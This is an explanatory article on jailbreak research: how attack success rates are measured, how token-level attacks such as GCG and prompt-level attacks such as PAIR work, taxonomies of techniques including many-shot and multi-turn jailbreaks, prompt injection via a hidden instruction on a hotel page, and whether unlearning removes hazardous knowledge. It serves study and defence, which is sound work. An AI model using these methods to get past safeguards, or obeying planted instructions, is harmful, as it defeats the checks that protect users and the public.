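# Jailbreak research, its assumption about harmful knowledge, and the limits of its attack categories

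## Jailbreaks and how language models are tested for misuse

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a language model give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reply to text with text. They learn to do this from a very large body of writing that includes chemistry textbooks, medical papers and discussions of computer security. Some of what they can write would help a person commit fraud, break into a network or make a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, other people look for ways past them, and a field of research has developed to measure how often those attempts succeed.

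Most jailbreak research tests whether a user can get a model to produce a forbidden answer. This approach assumes that a refusal keeps harmful knowledge from the user and that a forbidden answer provides it. The assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the usual way of testing models.

### How a model comes to refuse

After the first stage of its training, a language model has no particular tendency to decline requests. It predicts how a text continues, and a plausible continuation of a request for an insulting limerick is an insulting limerick. In a later stage, called refusal training, the developer shows the model many requests paired with the responses it wants, or scores the model's own attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model itself declines certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety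 document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes some of the training data for biology. OpenAI took examples partly from real use and partly from synthetic text built around threat scenarios, and it added cases where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

Refusing too many requests makes a model less useful. A nurse, for example, would have no use for a model that refused every question about viruses. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, slightly fewer than the 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The share of harmless biology questions that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

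Refusal training works from examples, so requests that don't resemble them can get through. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate systems that check requests or answers and block some of them. OpenAI uses two tiers for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower model compares the content with a list of threat types and blocks answers in the high-risk ones. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases. Sol also has classifiers that read the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while writing) and can pause an answer partway through for a second check.

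"Safeguards" include all of this, as well as monitoring accounts over time and limiting who can use the most sensitive capabilities. So a reported jailbreak may have bypassed one layer or several. OpenAI runs one of its own jailbreak tests on the model without its classifiers, and says that this measures a single layer. In academic tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, refusal training is usually the only safeguard.

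### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and, if it works, gets the answer they wanted. Prompt injection is a related problem in which a third party plants text that redirects the model. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to compare five hotels from their web pages, and one page contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to rank that hotel first. The traveller has done nothing wrong but gets a bad recommendation.

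The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows the wording of a forthcoming international standard and treats jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection in which the user supplies the text. OpenAI tests the two separately, though an addition to its document from August 2026 also uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions. The choice of label matters little as long as it is clear who wants the forbidden answer, which in research on misuse is the user.

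### The standard test

The usual experiment needs a list of forbidden requests, an attack and a judge. The attack may be token-level, found by searching over the small text units of the input, or prompt-level, working through the meaning of readable text. The researcher applies it to every request on the list, sends the results to the model and passes each answer to the judge. The judge is nowadays mostly another language model with written instructions, since people cannot read answers by the tens of thousands. It marks each answer as harmful or not, and the outcome is the attack success rate:

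attack success rate = requests that obtained an answer judged harmful ÷ all forbidden requests

Suppose a publisher has a chatbot about its crime novels that must never reveal the culprit. A tester writes 50 requests for the culprit's name, one for each novel. Without an attack, the chatbot reveals 2 of the 50, a success rate of 4%. With an attack, the judge counts 31 spoilers, or 62%. If the tester then allows two more tries on each of the 19 failed requests and 9 of them succeed, the rate rises to 40 of 50, or 80%, with the same chatbot and the same attack. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of tries. It also depends on the judge, because one that only checks whether the chatbot named a culprit will count wrong names too.

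Researchers usually reuse published lists of harmful requests instead of writing a new list for each experiment. AdvBench, a widely used list from 2023, contains 520 short commands, typically single sentences that tell the model to write or explain something plainly criminal. HarmBench, from 2024, has a standard set of 200 requests, many in the same blunt style. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, pairs 100 misuse requests with 100 harmless ones on matching themes, so that testers can see whether a defence also blocks ordinary questions.

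The MLCommons benchmark grew out of an existing safety test. Its requests cover hazards such as violent crime, privacy harms and specialised advice, and their writers wrote some as a naive user and others as a user with technical knowledge. Goel and colleagues give a model the requests with and without attacks, use the same judge for both, and call the drop in the share of acceptable answers the "Resilience Gap". The crime-novel chatbot's gap in its first round would be 58 percentage points (96% minus 38%). All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack.

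In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found a great deal of repetition in the request lists AdvBench and HarmBench. At a fairly loose similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. They also found overtly suspicious phrases, such as "without getting caught", that someone trying to hide harmful intent would be unlikely to use. They then reworded the requests to remove such language while keeping the purpose. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate had been 5.38% with the original wording and was 86.79% with the new one. HarmBench's average went up by almost as much, to 79.83%, after starting at 13.79%. A later version of the paper, with ten models, reports nearly the same increase.

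The exact size of that jump is somewhat uncertain because one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both reworded the requests and judged the answers. If it misread what a request was for, the mistake could pass through both steps unnoticed. But such an error would have to be enormous to explain a rise of 66 to 81 percentage points. The low rates on the original lists seem to have largely reflected how models react to certain words.

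The test still became dominant, for practical reasons. It is cheap to run because it needs only a few hundred requests, a model to question and a model to judge, with no volunteers or laboratory. Anyone can repeat it on new models because the lists of requests are public. Each request is scored yes or no, and the scores add up to a single percentage that fits in a table and that an automated attack can use as its target. Finding out whether a person could do anything with the answers would take far longer and cost far more. The yes-or-no scoring also introduces the assumption about knowledge, because it treats "yes" as harm done and "no" as harm averted, and nobody records what the user knew beforehand or learned from the exchange.

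### How the strongest models fared in 2026

The people who test frontier models (the most capable models of their time) mostly look for universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a wide range of forbidden requests. This is a stronger result than getting one forbidden answer to one request. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests such models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about its work, Davies contrasts a universal jailbreak with getting a model to say something toxic once. He compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it consistently yields harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project requires.

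OpenAI says universal jailbreaks concern it because they make attacks cheaper. Serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every turn soon faces high costs and worse results. OpenAI thinks any model probably has a universal jailbreak, and says it aims to make finding one slow and laborious.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to estimate the cost of that labour. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate exceeded 75% in at least one area. In the crime-novel example, a jailbreak would have to make the chatbot reveal at least 38 of its 50 endings. They tried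 1,000 attacks that they had assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that experts had assembled.

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
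| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

The dollar figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and for the two models at the bottom they are statistical lower bounds that assume a universal jailbreak exists. The figures still vary widely. More than three quarters of the expert attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and for cyberattacks alone FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking that model at $24. On the two models that the attacks broke, expert attacks did best in nearly the same areas as random attacks, so the experts did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

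The newer model was also not always better protected. Expert attacks on Grok 4.3 had included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology. Timm and colleagues found none in biology on its successor, Grok 4.5, but they found about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four areas. They argue that an attacker refused by one model can go to another, so the danger depends more on the weakest of the capable models than on the average.

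FAR.AI's two zeros come from attacks that were all fixed in advance. It left out the more powerful kind, which adjusts to the replies of the model under attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its testers could see things a real attacker would not: the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. They worked in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to their reports. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them held up through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model appeared to lose none of its ability on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and counter the particular jailbreaks it knew about, but the institute expects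 further testing to find similar ones.

So no universal jailbreak was found for the model in one test, yet it failed every round of another the same summer. These results are compatible because a count of zero only describes how a model fared against a given set of attacks. Timm and colleagues themselves present their standard as a minimum, which a model can meet without being secure. OpenAI's internal testing has the same limit. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks while the safeguards were running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak succeeded on 0% of the tasks, but this result doesn't cover other attacks.

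Even so, the safeguards have become harder to beat. In an earlier report on trends in frontier AI, which Computer Weekly covered, the UK institute said that every system it had tested could be bypassed, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Further progress depends partly on developers learning about the remaining weaknesses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one still have no safe and reliable way to report it.

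## Token-level and prompt-level attacks

Researchers usually sort jailbreaks into two families by what the attacker changes from one attempt to the next. A language model receives text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. In a token-level attack, the attacker swaps individual tokens and keeps the swaps that make a forbidden answer more likely, whether or not the resulting text is readable. In a prompt-level attack, the attacker changes the meaning or framing of readable text, such as who seems to be asking or why. The model receives tokens in both cases, so the families differ in how the attacker searches for a prompt that works.

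### Token-level attacks

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known token-level attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the forbidden request unchanged and appends a string of tokens. To improve the string step by step, the attacker needs a score that shows which failed strings came closer to working, and a record of refusals alone can't provide that.

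Zou and colleagues considered scoring the probability of one particular harmful answer, but saw two problems. Many different answers would satisfy the request, and a string fitted to one answer would be of little use for other requests. They score the probability of a compliant opening instead, a few words that agree to the request and restate it. A model writes by continuing the text so far, so after such an opening it tends to carry on with the answer. If q is the request, s the added string and y the compliant opening, the attacker's problem is:

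choose s to minimise L(s) = −log p(y | q, s)

Here p(y | q, s) is the probability that the model's answer begins with y when the model receives q followed by s. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each token in y given the tokens before it. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss L low when this probability is high.

In the example of the chatbot that must never reveal the culprit in a crime novel, suppose the compliant opening has four tokens. Without any added string, the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The first is low because the model would normally begin a refusal there. The product is 0.0036 and the loss is 5.63. If some string raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the product rises to 0.216 and the loss falls to 1.53. The loss doesn't depend on whether the chatbot then names the right culprit.

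The opening has to restate the request. If the attacker aimed only for an agreeable first word, the search might find a string that makes the model ignore the request and agree to do something else, such as tell a joke.

The search is hard because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 20 places to fill, there are about 3.5 × 10^89 possible strings, and 600,000 options for changing a single place. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate gradients, which estimate how each possible swap would change the loss, and then test only the promising swaps. Commercial chatbots give customers text but no gradients, so token-level attacks usually begin on an open-weight model. The resulting strings are unreadable because the formula rewards raising the probability of the opening and ignores grammar.

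Zou and colleagues obtained 99 of 100 forbidden behaviours from Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. They then optimised strings on several open-weight models at once and sent them to commercial models whose parameters they could not inspect. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but the rate on Anthropic's Claude was only 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

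These figures come from 2023 models and a lenient scoring method. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase from a set list, so even a rambling answer would count if it avoided those phrases.

### Prompt-level attacks

Most early jailbreaks that spread on social media were prompt-level. People wrote them by hand, for example by giving the model a character to play, and improved them by trial and error, which takes imagination and a lot of time.

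Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, handed the work to another language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which tries again. Formally, PAIR looks for a prompt P such that

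Judge(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's response to P.

The verdict is only yes or no, so there is no gradient to follow as there is in GCG. The attacker model uses the target's replies to choose what to try next, much as a person would.

Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 attempts per request. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna, 73% with Google's Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% with Meta's Llama 2, and on 3% and 0% with two versions of Claude. Its successes on Vicuna took 10 queries on average. GCG succeeded on 56% of the same requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama 2, using about 256,000 queries per request.

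The two query counts are not quite comparable, because GCG's is a fixed budget while PAIR's is an average over successful cases only. GCG's queries also go to the attacker's own copy of the model, where no developer can notice them. But neither difference comes close to explaining a gap that large.

GCG scored 99 out of 100 on Vicuna in one paper and 56% in the other, but the two papers used different requests, versions of Vicuna and judges. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and answers, then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. The rule-based judge from the GCG paper wrongly counted 23% of the failures as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, wrongly counted only 7% of the failures but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They preferred to undercount jailbreaks rather than overcount them, so their success rates are probably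 underestimates.

The paper that introduced PAIR also helped to establish the division between prompt-level and token-level attacks. Its introduction describes prompt-level attacks as readable but laborious, and token-level attacks as automatic but unreadable and needing many queries. It presents PAIR as a way to generate readable attacks automatically. Other researchers adopted the same division, sometimes under different names. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, uses "prompt crafting" and "token optimizing". Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) still used the division to sort earlier attacks in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*. They then ran GCG on two older open-weight models, where it succeeded on 28% to 54% of requests.

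### How the families compare

| | Token-level | Prompt-level |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the model's parameters, or those of a similar open-weight model | The ordinary chat or programming interface |
| Cost | Up to hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, though one string may work for many requests | Often a few dozen queries, plus a person's time or a second model |
| Readability | Usually unreadable | Reads as ordinary language |
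| Detectability | Easy for filters that reject improbable text | Hard for those filters, though stock patterns give some attacks away |

The row on access has the most exceptions. Attack strings that work on one model can also work on another, as the GCG results show, so *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) goes too far in holding that token-level attacks need gradients and therefore work only on open models. A genetic algorithm varies and recombines candidates and keeps the best, and *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes one as effectively a version of GCG that needs only the target's replies.

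*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, compares 34 attacks and classifies 23 as prompt-level, 8 as token-level and 3 as both. All 23 prompt-level attacks need only the ordinary interface. Of the 8 token-level attacks, 4 need the target's parameters, 2 search using a substitute model and 2 need only the ordinary interface.

How easily an attack is detected depends heavily on the filter. A common type of filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, and rejects any text above a threshold. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports an average perplexity of about 1,025 for GCG prompts against Vicuna and about 60 for PAIR prompts, both with a wide spread.

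An attack that *The Art of the Jailbreak* lists as ZULU, evidently named after the language, averages about 1,098. A text that millions of people could read easily can therefore score as high on such a filter as GCG's gibberish.

### Other ways to sort the same attacks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts attacks by the weakness in a model's training that makes them possible, and proposes two such causes. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. If the crime-novel chatbot has learned both to write any plot summary a reader asks for and to protect the ending, a request for a complete summary forces it to choose. Mismatched generalisation arises because refusal training covers a much narrower range of material than the first stage of training. If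 the chatbot learned Finnish in that first stage but the publisher gave it refusal training only in English, a question in Finnish might get it to name the culprit.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests. On GPT-4, two simple attacks that used competing objectives succeeded on 22% and 25% of the requests, and one that used mismatched generalisation succeeded on 34%. A combination that included all three succeeded on 94%. Claude v1.3 refused every request that used role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that technique. The training had left the underlying causes in place, since at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

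The two causes don't correspond one-to-one with the two families. GCG plausibly exploits both causes, because its compliant opening makes a refusal unlikely to follow and its strings are unlike anything in refusal training. Some attacks therefore fit more than one category when sorted by cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, for cases where refusal training covers a subject too thinly to withstand small changes in the input, but it still has a fourth class for mixed attacks.

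A simpler way to classify attacks is by the access they require. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, from black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs. From these categories, a developer can learn who could carry out an attack but little about how it works, since retraining a model and searching for a string of tokens both count as white-box.

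Classifying attacks by technique produces the longest lists. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked 48 students in Rome to attack Minerva, a small Italian-English model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations using seven families of technique. Many conversations included more than one.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
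|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or a story | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets the model's instructions against each other | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in complexity or distraction | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or applies pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up a misleading context in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
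| Obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 100 | 11.0% |

Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations, or 6.4%. Strings that earlier researchers had found by automatic search succeeded most often, in 12 of 51 conversations, but Giarrusso and colleagues treat these as a separate dimension, outside the seven families. The seven families in effect divide prompt-level attacks more finely. The participants were students who had two hours each and used a small model, so the results can't show how the techniques would rank on a frontier model.

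Xu and colleagues also list seven types, but theirs are different and include attacks that shuffle the text and attacks that another model writes. The names of attacks vary too. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 932 papers and found GCG in 376 of them under 29 different names. They treat GCG and PAIR as ways of generating attacks, not as types of attack, and sort the resulting attacks by the attacker's goal and the layer of defence they get past. They group GCG's strings with attacks that get past input filters, whereas Yi and colleagues say that filters easily reject such strings. Both can be right, because a filter that looks for harmful wording and one that measures perplexity catch different things.

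The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD, the taxonomy sorts attacks on AI systems of all kinds by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

### Cases that fit badly

Some attacks belong to both families. Yi and colleagues describe one called AutoDAN, which uses gradients to choose tokens but scores them for readability as well as for their effect. It therefore searches like a token-level attack but produces readable text like a prompt-level one. This text can get past perplexity filters, although the attack's best success rate on the chat version of Llama 2 was only 35%. (Another group gave the same name to a different attack.) *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) presents an attack that replaces one or two tokens in an otherwise readable prompt, and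 proposes a further level for it, the "representation level", because the attack changes what a harmless word stands for inside the model.

Multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker leads up to the forbidden request over several messages, raise a different difficulty. A reader might first ask about the crime novel's setting, then about the characters' motives, and only at the end about who did it. Xu and colleagues mark all five of their multi-turn attacks as prompt-level, which is correct in that the messages are readable, but they also give these attacks a type of their own. The early messages may each look harmless, so the attack depends on their order. PAIR also makes repeated attempts, but it is not multi-turn in this sense because only its attacker model has access to earlier attempts, while the target starts a new conversation each time.

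Many-shot jailbreaking also fits poorly into either category. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which a model complies with forbidden requests, and the target tends to continue the pattern. The prompt is readable and isn't found by searching over tokens, but the attack relies on the number of examples more than on any story or argument. Giarrusso and colleagues group it with attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, under the heading "data poisoning", where the poisoned data is the conversation's context.

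Elsewhere, data poisoning means planting harmful or misleading material in a model's training data, before any user types a prompt. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, also changes the model itself. Yi and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples undid a model's refusal training, and the model then gave harmful answers 95% of the time. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on mostly harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

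A jailbreak is an input, so fine-tuning and poisoned training data are not jailbreaks, though both can lead to the same forbidden answers. Researchers disagree about whether to count fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues class it as a white-box jailbreak, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds a third family for it, "model-level" jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues exclude it, as do Iyer and colleagues, who set aside 414 types of attack on training because these require a different kind of access. Excluding fine-tuning leaves out a great deal for open-weight models, since anyone who can retrain a model to stop refusing doesn't need to disguise a request.

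### What the classifications share

With the exception of attacks on training, all these schemes describe the same event: someone sends one model an abnormal input and succeeds if the model produces a forbidden output. Xu and colleagues define it most explicitly. They begin with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to the request, and a judge compares the model's response with the original. The jailbreak succeeds if

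Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

M appears only once in the definition because a single model has to supply the forbidden answer, although an attacker may use other models to write prompts or search for strings. T stands for the abnormality, which may be a string of gibberish, a story or a long build-up. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) calls this the "query-disguise" paradigm. Under this definition, a request that the model would answer as it stands is not a jailbreak, even if the answer might help someone with a harmful plan.

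The judge decides only whether the output is of the forbidden kind. Wei and colleagues say they did not score answers for quality or accuracy because they were studying how to get past refusals, though the answers often looked informative to them. Accuracy can suffer under these attacks. Iyer and colleagues broaden the definition of success for models that use tools, where an attacker may want an action instead of text, but for jailbreaks they still define success as harmful output. None of these definitions includes the person who reads the answer.

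People who build filters can fairly reply that their job is to recognise attacks, which requires knowing what attacks look like but not estimating how much harm they would do. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that labels for kinds of harm are of little use against gradual conversations, since the harm appears only near the end, while labels for techniques can identify the earlier steps. When they gave GPT-5 their list of techniques, the share of successful jailbreaks it recognised rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. All 91 conversations in the test were jailbreaks, so it could not measure how many innocent users the better detector would also have flagged.

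The division into token-level and prompt-level attacks helps a developer predict that a perplexity filter will stop much of GCG's output and little of PAIR's. But a developer who counts each blocked prompt as a harm prevented is also assuming that the answer would have helped the user cause harm.

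## Harmful knowledge and what it means to obtain it from a model

Counting a jailbreak as harm done, or a refusal as harm prevented, relies on five assumptions. The table lists each assumption with a jailbreak research practice that depends on it.

| Premise | Practice that depends on it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model holds the harmful knowledge. | Testers choose requests by how dangerous the subject is, without first checking whether the model could answer them. |
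| 2. An answer obtained by a jailbreak conveys it. | Judges mark an answer as harmful because it complies, often without checking whether it is correct. |
| 3. The user could not get it as easily elsewhere. | Testers report success rates without a comparison to a search engine or a library. |
| 4. Knowledge is what the user lacks. | Researchers score text and leave out materials, equipment and practice. |
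| 5. If the model refuses the forbidden request, the knowledge stays withheld. | Developers treat a fall in the success rate as a fall in risk. |

Suppose a reader gets the crime-novel chatbot to name a culprit. This spoils the novel only if the chatbot contains the ending, names the right person and is easier to consult than the book's last page. Premise 4 holds here because the name alone spoils the ending, but it would fail for a reader who wanted to write such a novel. Premise 5 fails if the chatbot refuses to name the culprit but lists the characters who appear in the sequel, since the reader could work out the culprit from that list.

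Many jailbreak papers make none of these assumptions. They claim only to have bypassed a safeguard, which can be true even if the model's answer is useless. Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of answers for this reason. Anyone who reads a success rate as a measure of danger, however, is making these assumptions.

### What "obtainable" can mean

Describing knowledge as obtainable from a model can mean four things. The knowledge may be present in the model, so that some input or a little further training brings it out. It may be expressible, meaning the model can state it in an answer. It may be usable by the person who receives the answer. It may also be available from other sources, so the user could get it without the model.

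A model asked for a baguette recipe may have learned the right oven temperature in training and still state a wrong one when the question comes in an unfamiliar form. It may also give the recipe correctly but in baker's percentages (each ingredient's weight relative to the flour), which a beginner might not be able to follow. The recipe is also available in most bread books.

The kind of knowledge also matters. In baking, the oven temperature is a fact, while the order and timing of mixing, resting and baking are a procedure. Telling by touch whether dough has rested long enough is a skill that a text can describe but people learn mostly by practice. A model can be reliable on facts but unreliable on procedures, where one wrong step may ruin the result.

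Premise 1 is about whether the knowledge is present in the model, so it matters only for requests whose answers need special knowledge, which an insulting limerick, for example, does not. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests a distinction between knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, and propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. The paper offers this distinction as a hypothesis to explain why removing documents from the training data works much better against knowledge than against propensities.

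### The WMDP benchmark

A direct test of premise 1 would ask models dangerous questions and compare their replies with an answer key, but publishing the key would spread the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead asks about closely related knowledge; WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The paper describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The version in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) has 3,668 questions.

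Each question concerns something that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is part of it. Similarly, someone could estimate whether a person can make croissants by asking how cold butter behaves in dough and what folding does to it, without mentioning croissants. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and Li and colleagues removed any that experts considered sensitive.

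Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and GPT-4 scored 81.6% and 51.8%. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models did about as well on these as on the public questions, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

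Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. Their questions also can't show whether the model would give useful and timely help to someone carrying out a plan. Some cover practical matters, such as what to do when an experiment fails, but the model only has to recognise the right answer among four options.

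A model can also pick the right option for the wrong reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so Zephyr's 65.5% is less impressive than it looks next to the 25% expected from random guessing. For their own experiments, they discarded every biology question that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868.

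Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the model may still have the knowledge. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that it probably doesn't, but *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a counterexample. The method redirects a model's activations while it is running and leaves its parameters unchanged. Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, barely changed. Since the parameters were the same, the low score showed only that the model could no longer express whatever they encoded.

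A model that has become worse at everything will also score low on WMDP, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats a low score alone as insufficient evidence that a model has forgotten the hazardous material in particular.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If it worked completely, premise 1 would be false for that model, and a user who got past its refusals would find nothing behind them. Li and colleagues make this argument, and they developed an unlearning method called CUT to go with the benchmark. CUT shows the model hazardous and harmless text and adjusts its parameters to minimise

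L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is low when the model's activations on hazardous text have shifted towards those of a novice. The method finds the direction of this shift by comparing the model's activations under a prompt that describes it as a novice in the subject with those under a prompt that describes it as an expert. L_retain is low when the activations on harmless text stay close to those of the original model, and α sets the weight of L_retain.

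CUT lowered Zephyr's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT was not very precise, though, since it also lowered the model's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%.

Li and colleagues then attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with the token-level attack GCG. They used only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. The original model answered both within 50 search steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

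Simpler methods worked better than GCG. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored the original performance almost completely. That data can't have taught the model the missing facts, so the model must still have had them after unlearning.

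*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that distinguishes removing knowledge from making it hard to reach. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the capitals of Europe. An attacker then retrains it on half of them and asks about the other half. Learning that Paris is the capital of France gives no clue to the capital of Latvia, so if the retrained model answers "Riga", the unlearning had only hidden the fact. In the paper's experiments, retraining on some of the removed facts restored 88% of the model's accuracy from before unlearning on the others.

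Li and colleagues found the same weakness in CUT, whose effect on cybersecurity questions disappeared after fine-tuning. They recommend CUT for models that a developer runs on its own servers, where users can't freely retrain them. In these models, hidden knowledge may be almost as safe as missing knowledge, provided that no wording of a question brings it out. This isn't true of open-weight models, because users can retrain them.

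Deciding what to remove is also a problem. Unlearning methods usually work from a collection of hazardous texts that accompanies WMDP. *SHRED* (2026) compares this collection with the correct answers to WMDP's questions and finds that only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers share even one longer keyword with it. For biology the share is 92.9%, though many matches are coincidences of wording. The models must have learned much of the tested knowledge elsewhere. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that even if a developer removed every relevant text, a model may rebuild the lost capability by combining harmless things it still knows.

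### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the filtering. They listed terms from the biology papers that accompany WMDP. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

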